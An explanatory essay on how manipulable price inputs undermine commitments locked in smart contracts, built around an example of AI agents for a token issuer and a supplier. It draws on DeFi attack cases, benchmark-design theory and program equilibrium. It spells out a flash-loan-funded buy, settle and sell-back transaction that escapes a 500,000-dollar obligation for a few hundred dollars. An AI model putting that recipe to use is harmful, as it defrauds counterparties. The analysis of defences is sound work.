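# Manipulable inputs and price oracles in commitments made by code

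## Why faithful code can still fail as a promise

In a commitment made by code, a party puts money or another asset under the control of a computer program whose fixed rules decide where the asset goes. Many of these programs depend on outside facts, such as a market price or the result of a vote. Someone who can change such a fact can change the outcome without altering the program. The best-documented cases come from decentralized finance, the trading and lending services that run as programs on blockchains. Attackers have repeatedly moved a price and then collected money from a program that relied on it.

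One example recurs throughout. A crypto token issuer's AI agent makes a deal with a supplier's AI agent. The issuer's agent locks 500,000 dollars in a program on a blockchain. If the token trades below 0.50 dollars at settlement, the program pays the money to the supplier's agent. Otherwise it returns the money to the issuer. A supplier that takes part of its pay in tokens might well want a guarantee like this. The token's true price, meaning its price if the issuer stayed out of the market, is 0.40 dollars, so the supplier ought to get the money. The code is correct, and the supplier's agent has checked it. But if the issuer buys enough tokens just before settlement to lift the price to 0.50 dollars, the program follows its code and returns the money to the issuer.

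### Commitments and their conditions

A commitment fixes in advance what a party will do, so that others can rely on it. Here the committing party is the issuer, acting through its agent, and the counterparty, who relies on the commitment, is the supplier. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which change a party's incentives (a penalty for backing out, say), from "hard" ones, which remove options, as when an invading army burns its boats. Locking the 500,000 dollars in the program is a hard device because the issuer can no longer spend the money elsewhere or refuse to hand it over.

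The issuer's promise is also conditional, and conditional promises can do things that unconditional ones cannot. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the first player commits to cooperating no matter what, the second gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects, and the promise has only made the first player easier to exploit. If the first player instead commits to cooperating if and only if the second does, the second gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Unconditional commitments can still help in other games. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that giving up a threat can encourage others to cooperate in some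 games.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitments back to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 about bargainers binding themselves to a conditional choice. Its short history also includes Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" of 2004, in which players submit computer programs that can inspect one another. In 2010 Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough supply of conditional commitments, players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as they could guarantee on their own.

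In these models, the condition concerns the other player's move or program, and that fact is given as part of the model. A real commitment program has to read such facts from outside its own code, and each fact it reads is an input. A program that paid the supplier 500,000 dollars on a fixed date, whatever happened, would need only the date as an input. The issuer's program also needs a price.

Some inputs are much harder to manipulate than others. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Whether a state has joined is a matter of public law, and no single member can fake it. The price of a lightly traded token is much easier to manipulate.

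### Smart contracts, oracles and trading pools

The program in the example is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page in the Ethereum blockchain's documentation, uses the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison of such programs to vending machines. A buyer puts in money and chooses a snack, and the machine dispenses it, with no shopkeeper who could change his mind. A smart contract has its own balance and runs as programmed, and nobody can reverse a payment it has made.

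These properties make smart contracts attractive to people who want AI agents to deal with strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists them among the mechanisms that could let agents from different organisations make enforceable promises. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a case close to the running example, in which agent A writes a smart contract that will pay agent B under certain conditions, and agent B verifies the contract before relying on it. The main limitation it identifies is that many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, and smart contracts are no use for these without a reliable digital connection to the facts.

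The connection is a problem because a smart contract cannot look up anything outside the blockchain. Thousands of computers, called nodes, run the same program and must get the same result to keep the blockchain's records consistent. *Oracles*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of a contract that requests an exchange rate from an ordinary website. The rate changes from moment to moment and the site may go down, so one node might compute 3 and another 7, and the nodes would no longer agree. Nodes therefore use only data already on the blockchain, which can show, for example, whether an account holds enough money for a payment.

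An oracle gets around this by delivering an outside fact to a smart contract. It usually fetches the fact from outside the blockchain and records it on the blockchain, where every node reads the same stored value. This lets the nodes agree on the value but doesn't make it correct, so they can all agree on a false price. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) points out that smart contracts treat whatever data reaches the blockchain as true, and in that sense an oracle creates the truth that a contract acts on.

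For the price of a token there is a shortcut, because much of the trading takes place on the blockchain itself. A trading pool is a smart contract that holds two assets and sets their price by the ratio of its reserves. In the most common design the pool keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

$$x \times y = k$$

Suppose a small pool holds 1,000 tokens and 400 dollars. Its price is 400/1,000, or 0.40 dollars per token, and the product of the two amounts, *k*, is 400,000. A trader pays in 100 dollars. The pool now holds 500 dollars, so it must hold 800 tokens to keep *k* the same, and the trader receives the other 200. The price shown rises to 500/800, or 0.625 dollars. (Real pools also charge a fee, which this example ignores.) In a pool a thousand times larger, the same 100 dollars would raise the price only to about 0.4002. The amount of money in a pool is called its depth, and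 the deeper the pool, the less a trade of a given size moves the price.

Another smart contract can read the pool's price directly because the reserves are already on the blockchain, so the pool serves as the oracle. (It can only compare assets on the blockchain, so its "dollars" are tokens pegged to the dollar.) *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralized finance, warns against using a pool's momentary price this way because traders can move it easily. The issuer's cost of moving the price depends on the pool's depth and on how fast other traders push it back.

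### A hidden escape, an omission and a moved input

The supplier could lose its money in three quite different ways, and only one of them is the subject here.

The code might contain a hidden way for the issuer to escape the promise. Ethereum's documentation includes a sample program for a cupcake vending machine, with a refill function that only the owner can use. That restriction is harmless, but if the same check guarded a function that withdraws money, the issuer could empty the contract just before settlement. The remedy is to read the code or hire someone who can.

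The code might also be an exact copy of an agreement that left something out. The rule pays the supplier if the token trades below 0.50 dollars at settlement and otherwise returns the money to the issuer. If nobody trades the token then, perhaps because it has become worthless, the condition for paying the supplier isn't met and the issuer gets the money. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system that blocks each of an AI agent's actions until the agent proves that the action respects a contract. They concede that enforcing an agreement's clauses cannot repair one "that says the wrong thing". They also have the parties separately review the evidence that the system's tools describe the world faithfully.

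That review concerns the remaining failure, in which the code is correct and the agreement covers the case, but somebody has manipulated the input. This failure can be identified by checking what the program would do with the true price of 0.40 dollars. If the code has a hidden withdrawal function, the issuer can take the money even at the true price. If nobody is trading, there is no true price to supply. In the running example, the program would pay the supplier, so the fault occurred before the price reached the program.

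A distorted price does not by itself show that the code was sound and only its input was manipulated. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a February 2026 attack on a token called XDK. Whenever someone sold XDK into its trading pool, a routine in the token's own code removed XDK from the pool without removing a matching share of the other asset. The attacker triggered the routine repeatedly, which made XDK scarce in the pool and drove up its price, and then sold at the inflated price. Earlier studies would probably have classified this as price manipulation. The paper traces it to the routine, which should never have been able to alter the pool's reserves in that way, so a programmer could have fixed it, whereas the supplier's contract has no faulty routine to fix.

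Their formal definition also helps with the supplier's case. It compares the actual outcome with what the same operation would have produced under the same outside conditions but without the interference, to determine whether the difference is large enough to matter. The "true price" of 0.40 dollars has to be a counterfactual of this kind, because once the issuer has bought enough tokens, the token really does trade at 0.50 dollars, and an oracle that reports that price is accurate.

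Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, distinguish manipulating what an oracle measures from the more familiar problem of corrupting its report. In their example, a landowner is paid according to how much carbon the soil holds. Sensors estimate the carbon from light reflected by the soil, and seven of the eight estimation models they calibrated gave higher readings when the soil was drier. A landowner who dries the site before the measurement gets paid for carbon that isn't there. Nobody has tampered with a sensor or a message, and the oracle relays "a true reading of an engineered reality". Making the oracle more honest would help neither the buyer nor the supplier of that carbon.

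### Outsiders and committing parties

In finance, the manipulator is usually an outsider who did not write the contract. Wu and colleagues collected 276 real attacks between October 2020 and March 2026 in which someone manipulated prices, reserves or similar values that a contract relied on, with total losses of 524 million dollars. They attribute the underlying failure to contracts trusting values that others can manipulate. The total is good evidence that contracts often rely on such values, but much weaker evidence of how often a contract's own author manipulates them, because the study defines these attacks as an adversary acting against a victim contract.

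A case from September 2026 shows the outsider's method. Nostra, a lending service, let customers borrow against its own token, NSTR. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), an attacker set up a thinly funded trading pool with a false price for NSTR, and that price appears to have reached Nostra's oracle. The oracle blended the false price with a sound one instead of rejecting it. Within an eleven-minute window, it valued the token at roughly 8,306 times its real price, and one account borrowed about 3.5 million dollars. One independent reconstruction valued the collateral for that loan at about 421 dollars. Pragma, the oracle's provider, says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk.

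Nostra may have been careless, but it had a motive to pay for a better oracle, because a lender that relies on a bad price loses its own money or its depositors' money. In the running example, the party that locked up the 500,000 dollars has the opposite motive, because it gets the money back if the price is wrong. The counterparty therefore cannot assume that the party who set up the contract tried to make its price input hard to manipulate.

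A committing party may also have powers that an outsider lacks, such as choosing the data source. According to the *Oracles* page, a request for data usually has to specify which sources to consult, how many nodes take part, what to do when they disagree, and how to combine their answers into one value. Whoever drafts the contract makes these choices, so an issuer could name a small pool whose price it knows it can move, while an outsider would have to find a contract that already uses a weak source.

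The drafter may also choose the wording and the settlement time. "Trades below 0.50 dollars at settlement" could refer to the last trade before a deadline or to the day's average price, and a single purchase might change the first while barely affecting the second. Markets are thinner at some hours than at others, and *SoK* notes that a thin market is cheaper to move. An issuer that expects to intervene would therefore pick an hour when few people trade.

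A token's issuer often holds a large stock of it and knows who the other large holders are. Song and colleagues say that a landowner who controls the measured site has "both the means and the motive" to manipulate it, and the issuer is in a similar position in the market for its token.

Finally, the committing party may run the machine that receives the input. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, imagine two self-driving cars at an intersection. Each car inspects the other's program to confirm that it will obey a shared signal. The signal tells the first car to proceed with caution and the second to stop, which in their payoff table is worth 6 to the first car and 2 to the second. If the first car takes the same signal to mean "go fast", it gets 7. Its owner therefore gains by making it misread the signal, and may be able to do so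 without altering the program that the other car inspected. Sun and colleagues suggest that each side would presumably need assurance about the other's inputs too. They also describe a related problem in which the commitment is credible but its inputs may not "reflect the true state of the world".

The issuer in the running example does not run the blockchain, so it cannot make the smart contract misread a price in this way. The issuer runs its own agent but does not need to corrupt it. The agent may have negotiated in good faith, locked up the full 500,000 dollars and kept every term of the deal, while somebody else at the company buys the tokens.

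## What a promise is worth when its author can move the input

Whether the issuer in the running example keeps its promise depends on a comparison of two losses. If the token's true price is below 0.50 dollars and the issuer leaves the market alone, it loses *L*, the 500,000 dollars it locked up. If it manipulates the price instead, it pays the cost of manipulation, *c*. With probability *q* somebody also catches it, and it then suffers a further loss *R* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. An issuer that cares only about its average loss therefore keeps the promise only when

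$$c + qR \ge L$$

The cost *c* is much smaller than the sum the issuer spends, because the tokens it buys are still worth something. In *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026) define it as the least an attacker must lose to move an oracle's price by a given factor, with every trade valued at the true price. Suppose the issuer spends a million dollars on tokens that are worth 900,000 at their true price, so that *c* is 100,000. If *q* is one in four and *R* is 400,000, manipulation costs the issuer 200,000 dollars on average. Paying the supplier would cost 300,000 more, so the issuer manipulates the price.

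Locking up more money doesn't help, because the program returns the whole sum once it reads a price of 0.50 dollars. With these numbers, the issuer would keep a promise of up to 200,000 dollars, but a contract for 500,000 or 5 million would pay the supplier nothing. In effect, the issuer holds an option to either pay what it owes or spend 200,000 dollars to make the debt disappear. The supplier receives none of that 200,000 unless it happens to be selling tokens while the issuer is buying.

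If a court also orders the manipulator to repay the debt, *R* grows with *L*. Each extra dollar promised still adds a full dollar to the gain from manipulation but only *q* dollars to the expected punishment, so larger promises remain harder to believe unless detection is certain.

The 500,000-dollar promise still has some value, because *c* depends on how far the price has to move. Suppose, for simplicity, that raising the price by one cent costs the issuer 10,000 dollars. Lifting it from 0.49 to 0.50 dollars then costs 10,000 dollars, and lifting it from 0.10 to 0.50 costs 400,000. With an expected punishment of 100,000 dollars added, the issuer is indifferent at a price of 0.10. The supplier thought it had a guarantee against any price below 0.50, but it has one only against a price of 0.10 or less, which may still be worth having.

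### Pressure from both sides, shared inputs and hidden costs

The supplier can also manipulate the price. If the token's true price is a little above 0.50 dollars, the supplier is due nothing, but it gains 500,000 by pushing the price below 0.50. Müller and colleagues show that in the standard kind of trading pool, multiplying the price by some factor costs the same as dividing it by that factor. For a pool holding a given amount of dollars, raising the price from 0.40 to 0.50 therefore costs the issuer about as much as lowering it from 0.625 to just under 0.50 costs the supplier. Lending on blockchains has the same two-sided problem. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, points out that a borrower may inflate the price of its collateral to borrow too much, while somebody else may deflate the price to force the collateral's sale.

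However, defending the true price is cheaper than attacking it. If the issuer has bid the token up to 0.50 dollars, a supplier that already holds tokens can sell them for more than they are worth, which pushes the price back down. But the supplier needs time to react, and if the contract reads the price at a single instant, the issuer can buy just before the reading, too late for the supplier to respond.

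A more serious difficulty arises when several promises rest on one input. Suppose the market is deeper, so that manipulation costs the issuer 600,000 dollars on average, including the expected punishment. A supplier who checks the inequality finds that 600,000 exceeds 500,000 and accepts. But if the issuer has made the same promise to ten suppliers, a single purchase of tokens releases it from all ten. It saves 5 million dollars for the same 600,000. Ten victims might well mean a higher *q* and a higher *R*, but these would have to rise a great deal to close the gap. The condition that matters compares the cost with the sum of the gains:

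$$c + qR \ge L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_{10}$$

Each supplier could do its own check correctly and still lose its money.

Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, include this sum in their test of an oracle. In their design, token holders report what happened, and those who report falsely lose the future income from their tokens. The oracle is safe only if the loss from making it report falsely exceeds the total benefit to all the reporters. That total includes benefits from side bets, which outsiders can settle by the oracle's answer without paying for it. Williams and Peterson call this the "parasite problem" and conjecture that no public oracle can solve it. Even reading every contract on the blockchain would not be enough for the supplier, since the issuer might have a private bet on the token's price elsewhere.

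The best-known shared input in ordinary finance is LIBOR, an interest rate at which large banks could supposedly borrow from one another. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that contracts worth 200 trillion dollars depended on it, while the volume of actual loans behind it was tiny by comparison. By February 2017, a single US regulator had fined dealers 5.29 billion dollars for manipulating LIBOR and similar benchmarks.

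So far the supplier has known *c*. Usually it won't, because *c* depends on who else would trade, how many tokens the issuer already holds and what arrangements it has with other holders. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of issuer. Manipulation costs the reliable kind 600,000 dollars on average, so it pays its debts. It costs the unreliable kind 200,000, so it manipulates instead. The token has a 40 percent chance of ending below 0.50 dollars, so a reliable issuer's promise is worth 200,000 dollars on average (40 percent of 500,000). A risk-neutral supplier that can't tell the two kinds apart will value the promise at half that, or 100,000. The reliable issuer won't sell at that price because it expects to pay out 200,000. The unreliable one will, because it expects to spend only 80,000 on manipulation, so suppliers are left with the issuers that don't pay.

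A bigger deposit can't distinguish a reliable issuer from an unreliable one, because the unreliable issuer expects to get its deposit back. A bond could distinguish them if its forfeiture did not depend on the same price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A supplier who overestimates *c* can therefore find a promise credible even when the issuer has a strong incentive to break it.

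### Contracts on facts that one party can falsify

Economists studied closely related problems long before smart contracts existed. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a party with a random income that the other party can learn only through costly but error-free verification. Townsend proves that the payment must be a fixed sum whenever there is no verification. If it varied, the informed party would always act as though its income were whichever figure made the payment smallest. When there is verification, the payment plus the cost of verifying must be less than the fixed sum, or the informed party would not ask for verification.

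Townsend then looks for the best contract of this kind when the party with the random income dislikes risk. Under his assumptions about the cost of verification, the parties verify only when income falls below some level. The result looks like ordinary debt, where a firm pays a fixed amount unless it declares bankruptcy and opens its books. (He also finds that verifying at random can do better still.)

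Townsend's logic, applied to the token, would reverse the burden of proof. The program would pay the supplier 500,000 dollars by default, and the issuer could get the money back only by paying an auditor to establish that the token was honestly trading at 0.50 dollars or more. If the audit cost 20,000 dollars and never erred, an issuer would request one if and only if it was entitled to the money. The assumption that the audit never errs is a problem, because an auditor can see the price at which the token traded but would have to work out what the price would have been without the issuer's purchases.

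Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, assume the opposite, which fits a token price better: everybody can see the fact, but one party can falsify it at a cost. That party is risk-averse and has a random endowment, while the other is risk-neutral and has a certain one. For a broad class of falsification costs, they find that the best contract that gives no reason to falsify is flat up to some level of the endowment, then rises by less than one dollar for each extra dollar of endowment.

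A party has no reason to misstate a fact if each unit of misstatement saves it less than that unit costs, and limiting the slope keeps the savings below that cost. The issuer's contract has no such limit. At 0.50 dollars its payment drops from 500,000 dollars to zero, so a change of a fraction of a cent can be worth half a million dollars.

Suppose the program instead paid the supplier 10,000 dollars for every cent by which the token fell short of 0.50 dollars. With *c* at 10,000 dollars a cent, as before, raising the price by a cent would cost the issuer as much as it saved, so any risk of punishment would make honesty the better choice. At a true price of 0.40 dollars, the supplier would get 100,000 dollars, whereas the original contract would leave it with nothing. If the price collapsed to 0.10 dollars, the supplier would get 400,000 dollars rather than the original 500,000.

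In a real trading pool, however, the cost of a small distortion grows roughly with the square of its size, according to Müller and colleagues, so a very small distortion costs almost nothing. The issuer would still distort the price a little. That may be tolerable. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract overall may in general involve some falsification, though they give conditions under which it involves none.

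### Benchmarks that resist manipulation

A designer can instead leave the payment alone and change how the program computes the price. Duffie and Dworczak study an administrator who estimates an asset's true value from the trades of *n* people, some of whom gain or lose money depending on the estimate. The administrator sees the price and size of each trade and chooses how much weight, *f(s)*, to give a trade of size *s*. They assume that each trader makes one trade, traders don't collude, the administrator can't fine anyone, and as many traders want a higher estimate as want a lower one.

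Consider a trader who gains *B* dollars for each dollar by which the benchmark moves. By distorting the price of a trade by *z* the trader gains *B f(s) z* and loses *γ s z*, where *γ* measures how expensive it is to trade away from the market price. Manipulation doesn't pay if *B f(s)* is at most *γs* for every possible trade size. Since the weights have to average 1/*n* for the estimate to be unbiased, the administrator can rule out all manipulation if and only if

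$$B_{max} \le n\,\gamma\,E[s]$$

where *B<sub>max</sub>* is the largest stake any trader has in the benchmark and *E[s]* is the average size of an honest trade. This has much the same form as the supplier's inequality, with the gain on one side and the cost on the other. Duffie and Dworczak think real markets are likely to violate it, especially when few people trade the underlying asset and many contracts depend on its price, as with LIBOR.

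The best benchmark may also allow manipulation that it could prevent. In one of their examples, with ten traders, the administrator can keep everyone honest and achieve a mean squared error of about 0.167. A different weighting lowers the error to about 0.16, although each trader then manipulates with a probability of one in five. Keeping everyone honest requires giving small trades very little weight, which discards good information. The best weighting still gives small trades little weight, because they are cheap to distort, but it levels off for large trades so that the most strongly motivated traders can't keep gaining influence by making larger ones.

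That goal is sensible for an administrator who serves a whole market, but much less useful to the supplier. In the model, the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average, whereas in the running example everyone knows which way the issuer wants the price to go, and the supplier loses everything if one push succeeds at settlement.

Hernando-Veciana asks which formula makes a given distortion as expensive as possible, which is closer to the supplier's question. The comparison covers all formulas that give the midpoint whenever the prices are spread symmetrically around one. If the cost of manipulating a price rises ever more steeply with the size of the distortion, and there is no fixed cost per price, the ordinary mean is best, because the cheapest attack moves every price a little and no formula can resist that better. If each manipulated price carries a fixed cost and the size of the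 distortion is free, the median is best, because an attacker has to move about half the prices to shift it, whereas a single extreme price can move the mean by any amount. In both cases a good formula raises *c*, but the supplier still has to ask whether *c* is high enough.

### Source code as an input

Some commitments depend on the other party's program rather than on a price. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), players submit programs to a shared computer that can both compare them as text and run them. Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz extends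 the idea to other games and gets much the same range of outcomes as Kalai and colleagues later did for conditional commitments.

The shared computer is essential here because it guarantees that the program it compares is the program it runs. Without it, a player could show the matching program but run one that always defects, getting 5 points and leaving its partner with nothing. That is 2 points more than honest cooperation brings, so cooperation survives only if forging the code would lose the player at least 2 points, counting any expected punishment. The supplier's inequality has the same form, but the input there is a price instead of a program's text.

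In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap in a program that takes any action it likes while its opponent's observation stays exactly the same. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game without randomising. All the extra cooperation disappears, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. One player who can forge what the other sees is enough for this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the forger will defect whatever code it has shown, so its partner does better to defect too.

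Cleverer programs don't solve this. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's code instead, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Other programs look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. These methods tolerate differences in how the code is written, but they can only examine the code that the opponent handed over. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code that someone can modify after inspection as one obstacle to such commitments.

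Cryptography can make the swap much harder. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a proof that a program with a known fingerprint turned certain inputs into a certain output. If anyone alters the program, the fingerprint changes and the proof fails. That would stop the forger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not the issuer, whose contract does run as written on a price of 0.50 dollars. Some of the inputs can also be private, so the counterparty may not see what the program read.

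### Threats that everyone would regret

An input that the committing party can move can be useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems' ability to bind themselves could backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high and by enabling extortion and brinkmanship. Suppose that one company's agent, in a dispute with a rival, sets up a program that will destroy a jointly owned asset unless an oracle reports by noon that the rival has conceded. The rival's agent misunderstands the threat and does nothing, so each company is about to lose a million dollars. If the first company can get a false concession into the oracle for 50,000 dollars, it will, and both companies will be better off.

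The same escape weakens the threat from the start, since a rival that knows about it has less reason to give in. This is welcome if the threat is extortion, but less so if it was meant to deter an attack.

But a clause allowing cancellation by mutual consent is a narrower way out of a threat that both sides regret. The two companies would use it at once. The issuer could not use it to escape its debt, because the supplier would refuse. If the issuer can move the price, however, it can escape without the supplier's consent. The case for a movable input is stronger when there is no time to get consent, or when the threat would mainly hurt people who have no say in the contract.

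## Prices read from a single trading pool, and flash loans

So far *c*, the issuer's cost of manipulation, has been an invented number. If the contract reads its price from a single trading pool, anyone can calculate *c* from the pool's reserves, and it can be very small.

### What it costs to move a pool's price

In a pool of *x* tokens and *y* dollars, a buyer who pays in a tiny sum Δ*y* takes out a tiny number of tokens Δ*x*, and the product of the reserves has to stay the same:

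$$(x - \Delta x)(y + \Delta y) = xy$$

Multiplying this out and ignoring the product of the two tiny amounts gives *x*Δ*y* = *y*Δ*x*. The buyer therefore pays Δ*y*/Δ*x* = *y*/*x* dollars per token, which is why the ratio of the reserves is the price. In a larger purchase, the price rises as the trade proceeds, so the buyer pays more per token on average.

Now let the issuer raise the price by a factor *r*. The pool starts with *x*<sub>0</sub> tokens and *y*<sub>0</sub> dollars and ends with *x*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub>. The new price has to be *r* times the old one, and the product has to stay the same:

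$$\frac{y_1}{x_1} = r\,\frac{y_0}{x_0}, \qquad x_1 y_1 = x_0 y_0$$

Multiplying the two equations together gives *y*<sub>1</sub>² = *r y*<sub>0</sub>², so the pool ends with *y*<sub>0</sub>√*r* dollars and *x*<sub>0</sub>/√*r* tokens. The issuer must therefore pay in

$$y_0(\sqrt{r} - 1)$$

dollars. In return it gets *x*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/√*r*) tokens. If the starting price was the true one, these are worth *y*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/√*r*) dollars, and the issuer's loss is the difference:

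$$c = y_0\left(\sqrt{r} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} - 2\right)$$

These formulas are standard, and Müller and colleagues base their analysis of oracles on them. The quantity *y*<sub>0</sub> counts only the dollars in the pool. The tokens in the pool are worth the same amount, so a pool with 2 million dollars in total assets has a *y*<sub>0</sub> of 1 million.

Suppose the issuer's contract reads a pool that holds 1,000,000 dollars and 2.5 million tokens, which gives the true price of 0.40 dollars. To raise the price to 0.50, an *r* of 1.25, the issuer has to spend about 118,000 dollars and gets about 264,000 tokens at an average price of just under 0.45. Those tokens are worth about 105,500 dollars at the true price, so the issuer loses about 12,500 dollars and saves 500,000.

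For this loss alone to deter the issuer, the pool would have to be forty times as deep, with about 40 million dollars on the dollar side. The requirement depends heavily on how far the true price is from 0.50:

| True price (dollars) | Purchase needed, million-dollar pool | Loss, million-dollar pool | Dollars a pool would need for the loss to reach 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 10,200 | 100 | 4.9 billion |
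| 0.40 | 118,000 | 12,500 | 40 million |
| 0.30 | 291,000 | 65,600 | 7.6 million |
| 0.20 | 581,000 | 214,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.125 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |

With a million dollars in the pool and no fear of punishment, the issuer would pay the supplier only if the true price were 0.125 dollars or less. If the true price were close to 0.50 dollars, a small token could not plausibly have a pool deep enough for the issuer to pay.

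The pool's depth can also change after the supplier has checked it, because people who put money into a pool can generally withdraw it. If the issuer had supplied nine tenths of this pool, it could withdraw its share the day before settlement. Raising the price to 0.50 would then cost it about 1,250 dollars.

Some newer pools also let their funders confine their money to a chosen range of prices, so the depth differs from one price to the next. Müller and colleagues suggest applying the formulas in small steps, using the depth available at each price. The supplier would then need to know how much money lies between 0.40 and 0.50 dollars, since the pool's total could be misleading.

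### Buying, settling and selling back in one transaction

The issuer loses 12,500 dollars only if it still holds its tokens when the price falls back, as it normally would. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps, would see the token selling for 0.50 dollars in the pool and 0.40 elsewhere. They would sell tokens to the pool until the gap closed, profiting at the issuer's expense.

The issuer would do better to sell its own tokens to the pool before anyone else does. The pool prices trades along the same curve in both directions, so selling all 264,000 tokens back would return the 118,000 dollars, less trading fees.

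On a blockchain like Ethereum, the issuer can make sure that it gets there first. A single transaction can contain a whole series of steps, and nobody else's trade can come between them. If the contract lets anyone trigger settlement once the date has arrived, the issuer can write a transaction that does the following:

1. Buy 264,000 tokens from the pool, which raises the price to 0.50 dollars.
2. Trigger settlement. The contract reads 0.50 and returns the 500,000 dollars.
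3. Sell the 264,000 tokens back to the pool, which lowers the price to 0.40.

The issuer pays a 0.3 percent trading fee, about 350 dollars, on each of the two trades. It escapes a debt of 500,000 dollars for about 700 dollars plus the network's transaction fee. The price returns to its earlier level before anyone else can trade. In *So you want to use a price oracle*, the security researcher samczsun (2020) compares reading a price mid-transaction to reading a scale before it has settled.

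A deep pool gives much less protection against this version. In the 40-million-dollar pool, where the ordinary loss would have deterred the issuer, the purchase is about 4.7 million dollars but the fees are only 28,000. The pool would need to hold about 700 million dollars for the fees alone to reach 500,000. A busy market for the token elsewhere doesn't help, because its traders can't act until the transaction is over.

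The contract could let only the supplier trigger settlement. But then, if the true price were 0.60 dollars, the supplier could use the same trick to push the pool's price just below 0.50, again for a few hundred dollars in fees. The issuer might also still manipulate the price by getting its purchase placed immediately before the supplier's transaction and its sale immediately after. For this it would need an arrangement with whoever decides the order of transactions in that block (the batch of transactions that the network adds to its records at one time). samczsun warned in 2020 that such collaboration was becoming more common.

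A delay makes manipulation more expensive. For services that people enter and leave, samczsun suggests that waiting a single block between the two may be enough. The supplier's contract could similarly use the price left at the end of an earlier block. The issuer would then have to leave the price at 0.50 while other people were free to trade, which brings its cost back up to something like 12,500 dollars. That is an improvement on 700 but still a small fraction of 500,000. (Averaging the price over a longer period takes the same idea further.)

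### Borrowing the money for an instant

The issuer needs 118,000 dollars for only a fraction of a second and can borrow the money through a flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. The lender is a smart contract. It transfers the money, lets the borrower's steps run, and then checks that the borrower has returned the money with any fee. If not, the network reverses the entire transaction, including the loan.

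A lender therefore doesn't need to know who the borrower is or whether they are solvent. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* that a loan is so limited only by the size of the lender's pool. The largest such pool, run by the lending service Aave, held more than a billion dollars in September 2020.

The loans were also cheap. Cao, Zou and Cheng (2021), in *Flashot*, list fees of 0.09 percent at Aave and practically nothing at dYdX, another service. At Aave's rate the issuer would pay about 106 dollars to borrow 118,000. It could repay the loan by selling its tokens and cover the fees out of the 500,000 dollars the contract had just returned.

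A failed attempt also costs the issuer little. If someone else trades in the pool first and the price stops at 0.49 dollars, the issuer's transaction can cancel itself, and the issuer loses only the processing charge.

Flash loans have legitimate uses. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 of them at Aave between January and September 2020 and found that borrowers used most of them to close price gaps between markets or to sell off the collateral behind bad debts. The issuer's contract would fail even without flash loans, because anyone with 118,000 dollars of their own could carry out the same three steps.

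The danger of reading prices from a single trading pool was clear before most people had heard of flash loans. In September 2019, some months before Aave began to advertise them, samczsun's *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit* described how to trick two lending services. One of them, DDEX, took the price of DAI, a token pegged to the dollar, partly from a Uniswap trading pool. In a simulation that began with 25,000 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and no flash loan, samczsun pushed DDEX's price for DAI from 1.00 to about 16 dollars, enough to borrow all of DDEX's 122 ether against some 2,400 DAI. After reversing the trades, the simulated attacker had gained 72 ether.

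DDEX responded by accepting only prices between 0.95 and 1.05 dollars. This works for a token that is supposed to be worth a dollar, but the issuer's token has no target price, and the supplier's contract exists because the token's price might fall a long way.

The other service, bZx, could be exploited with even less money. Its price source included a market where people could post offers to buy a token called WAX. In samczsun's simulation, the attacker offered 10 ether for a single WAX, which raised bZx's price for the token from roughly zero to 10 ether. The attacker then borrowed against WAX at that price and withdrew the offer, making a profit of about 1,170 ether. The pool formulas don't apply to a source like this, where an offer that nobody accepts can set the price.

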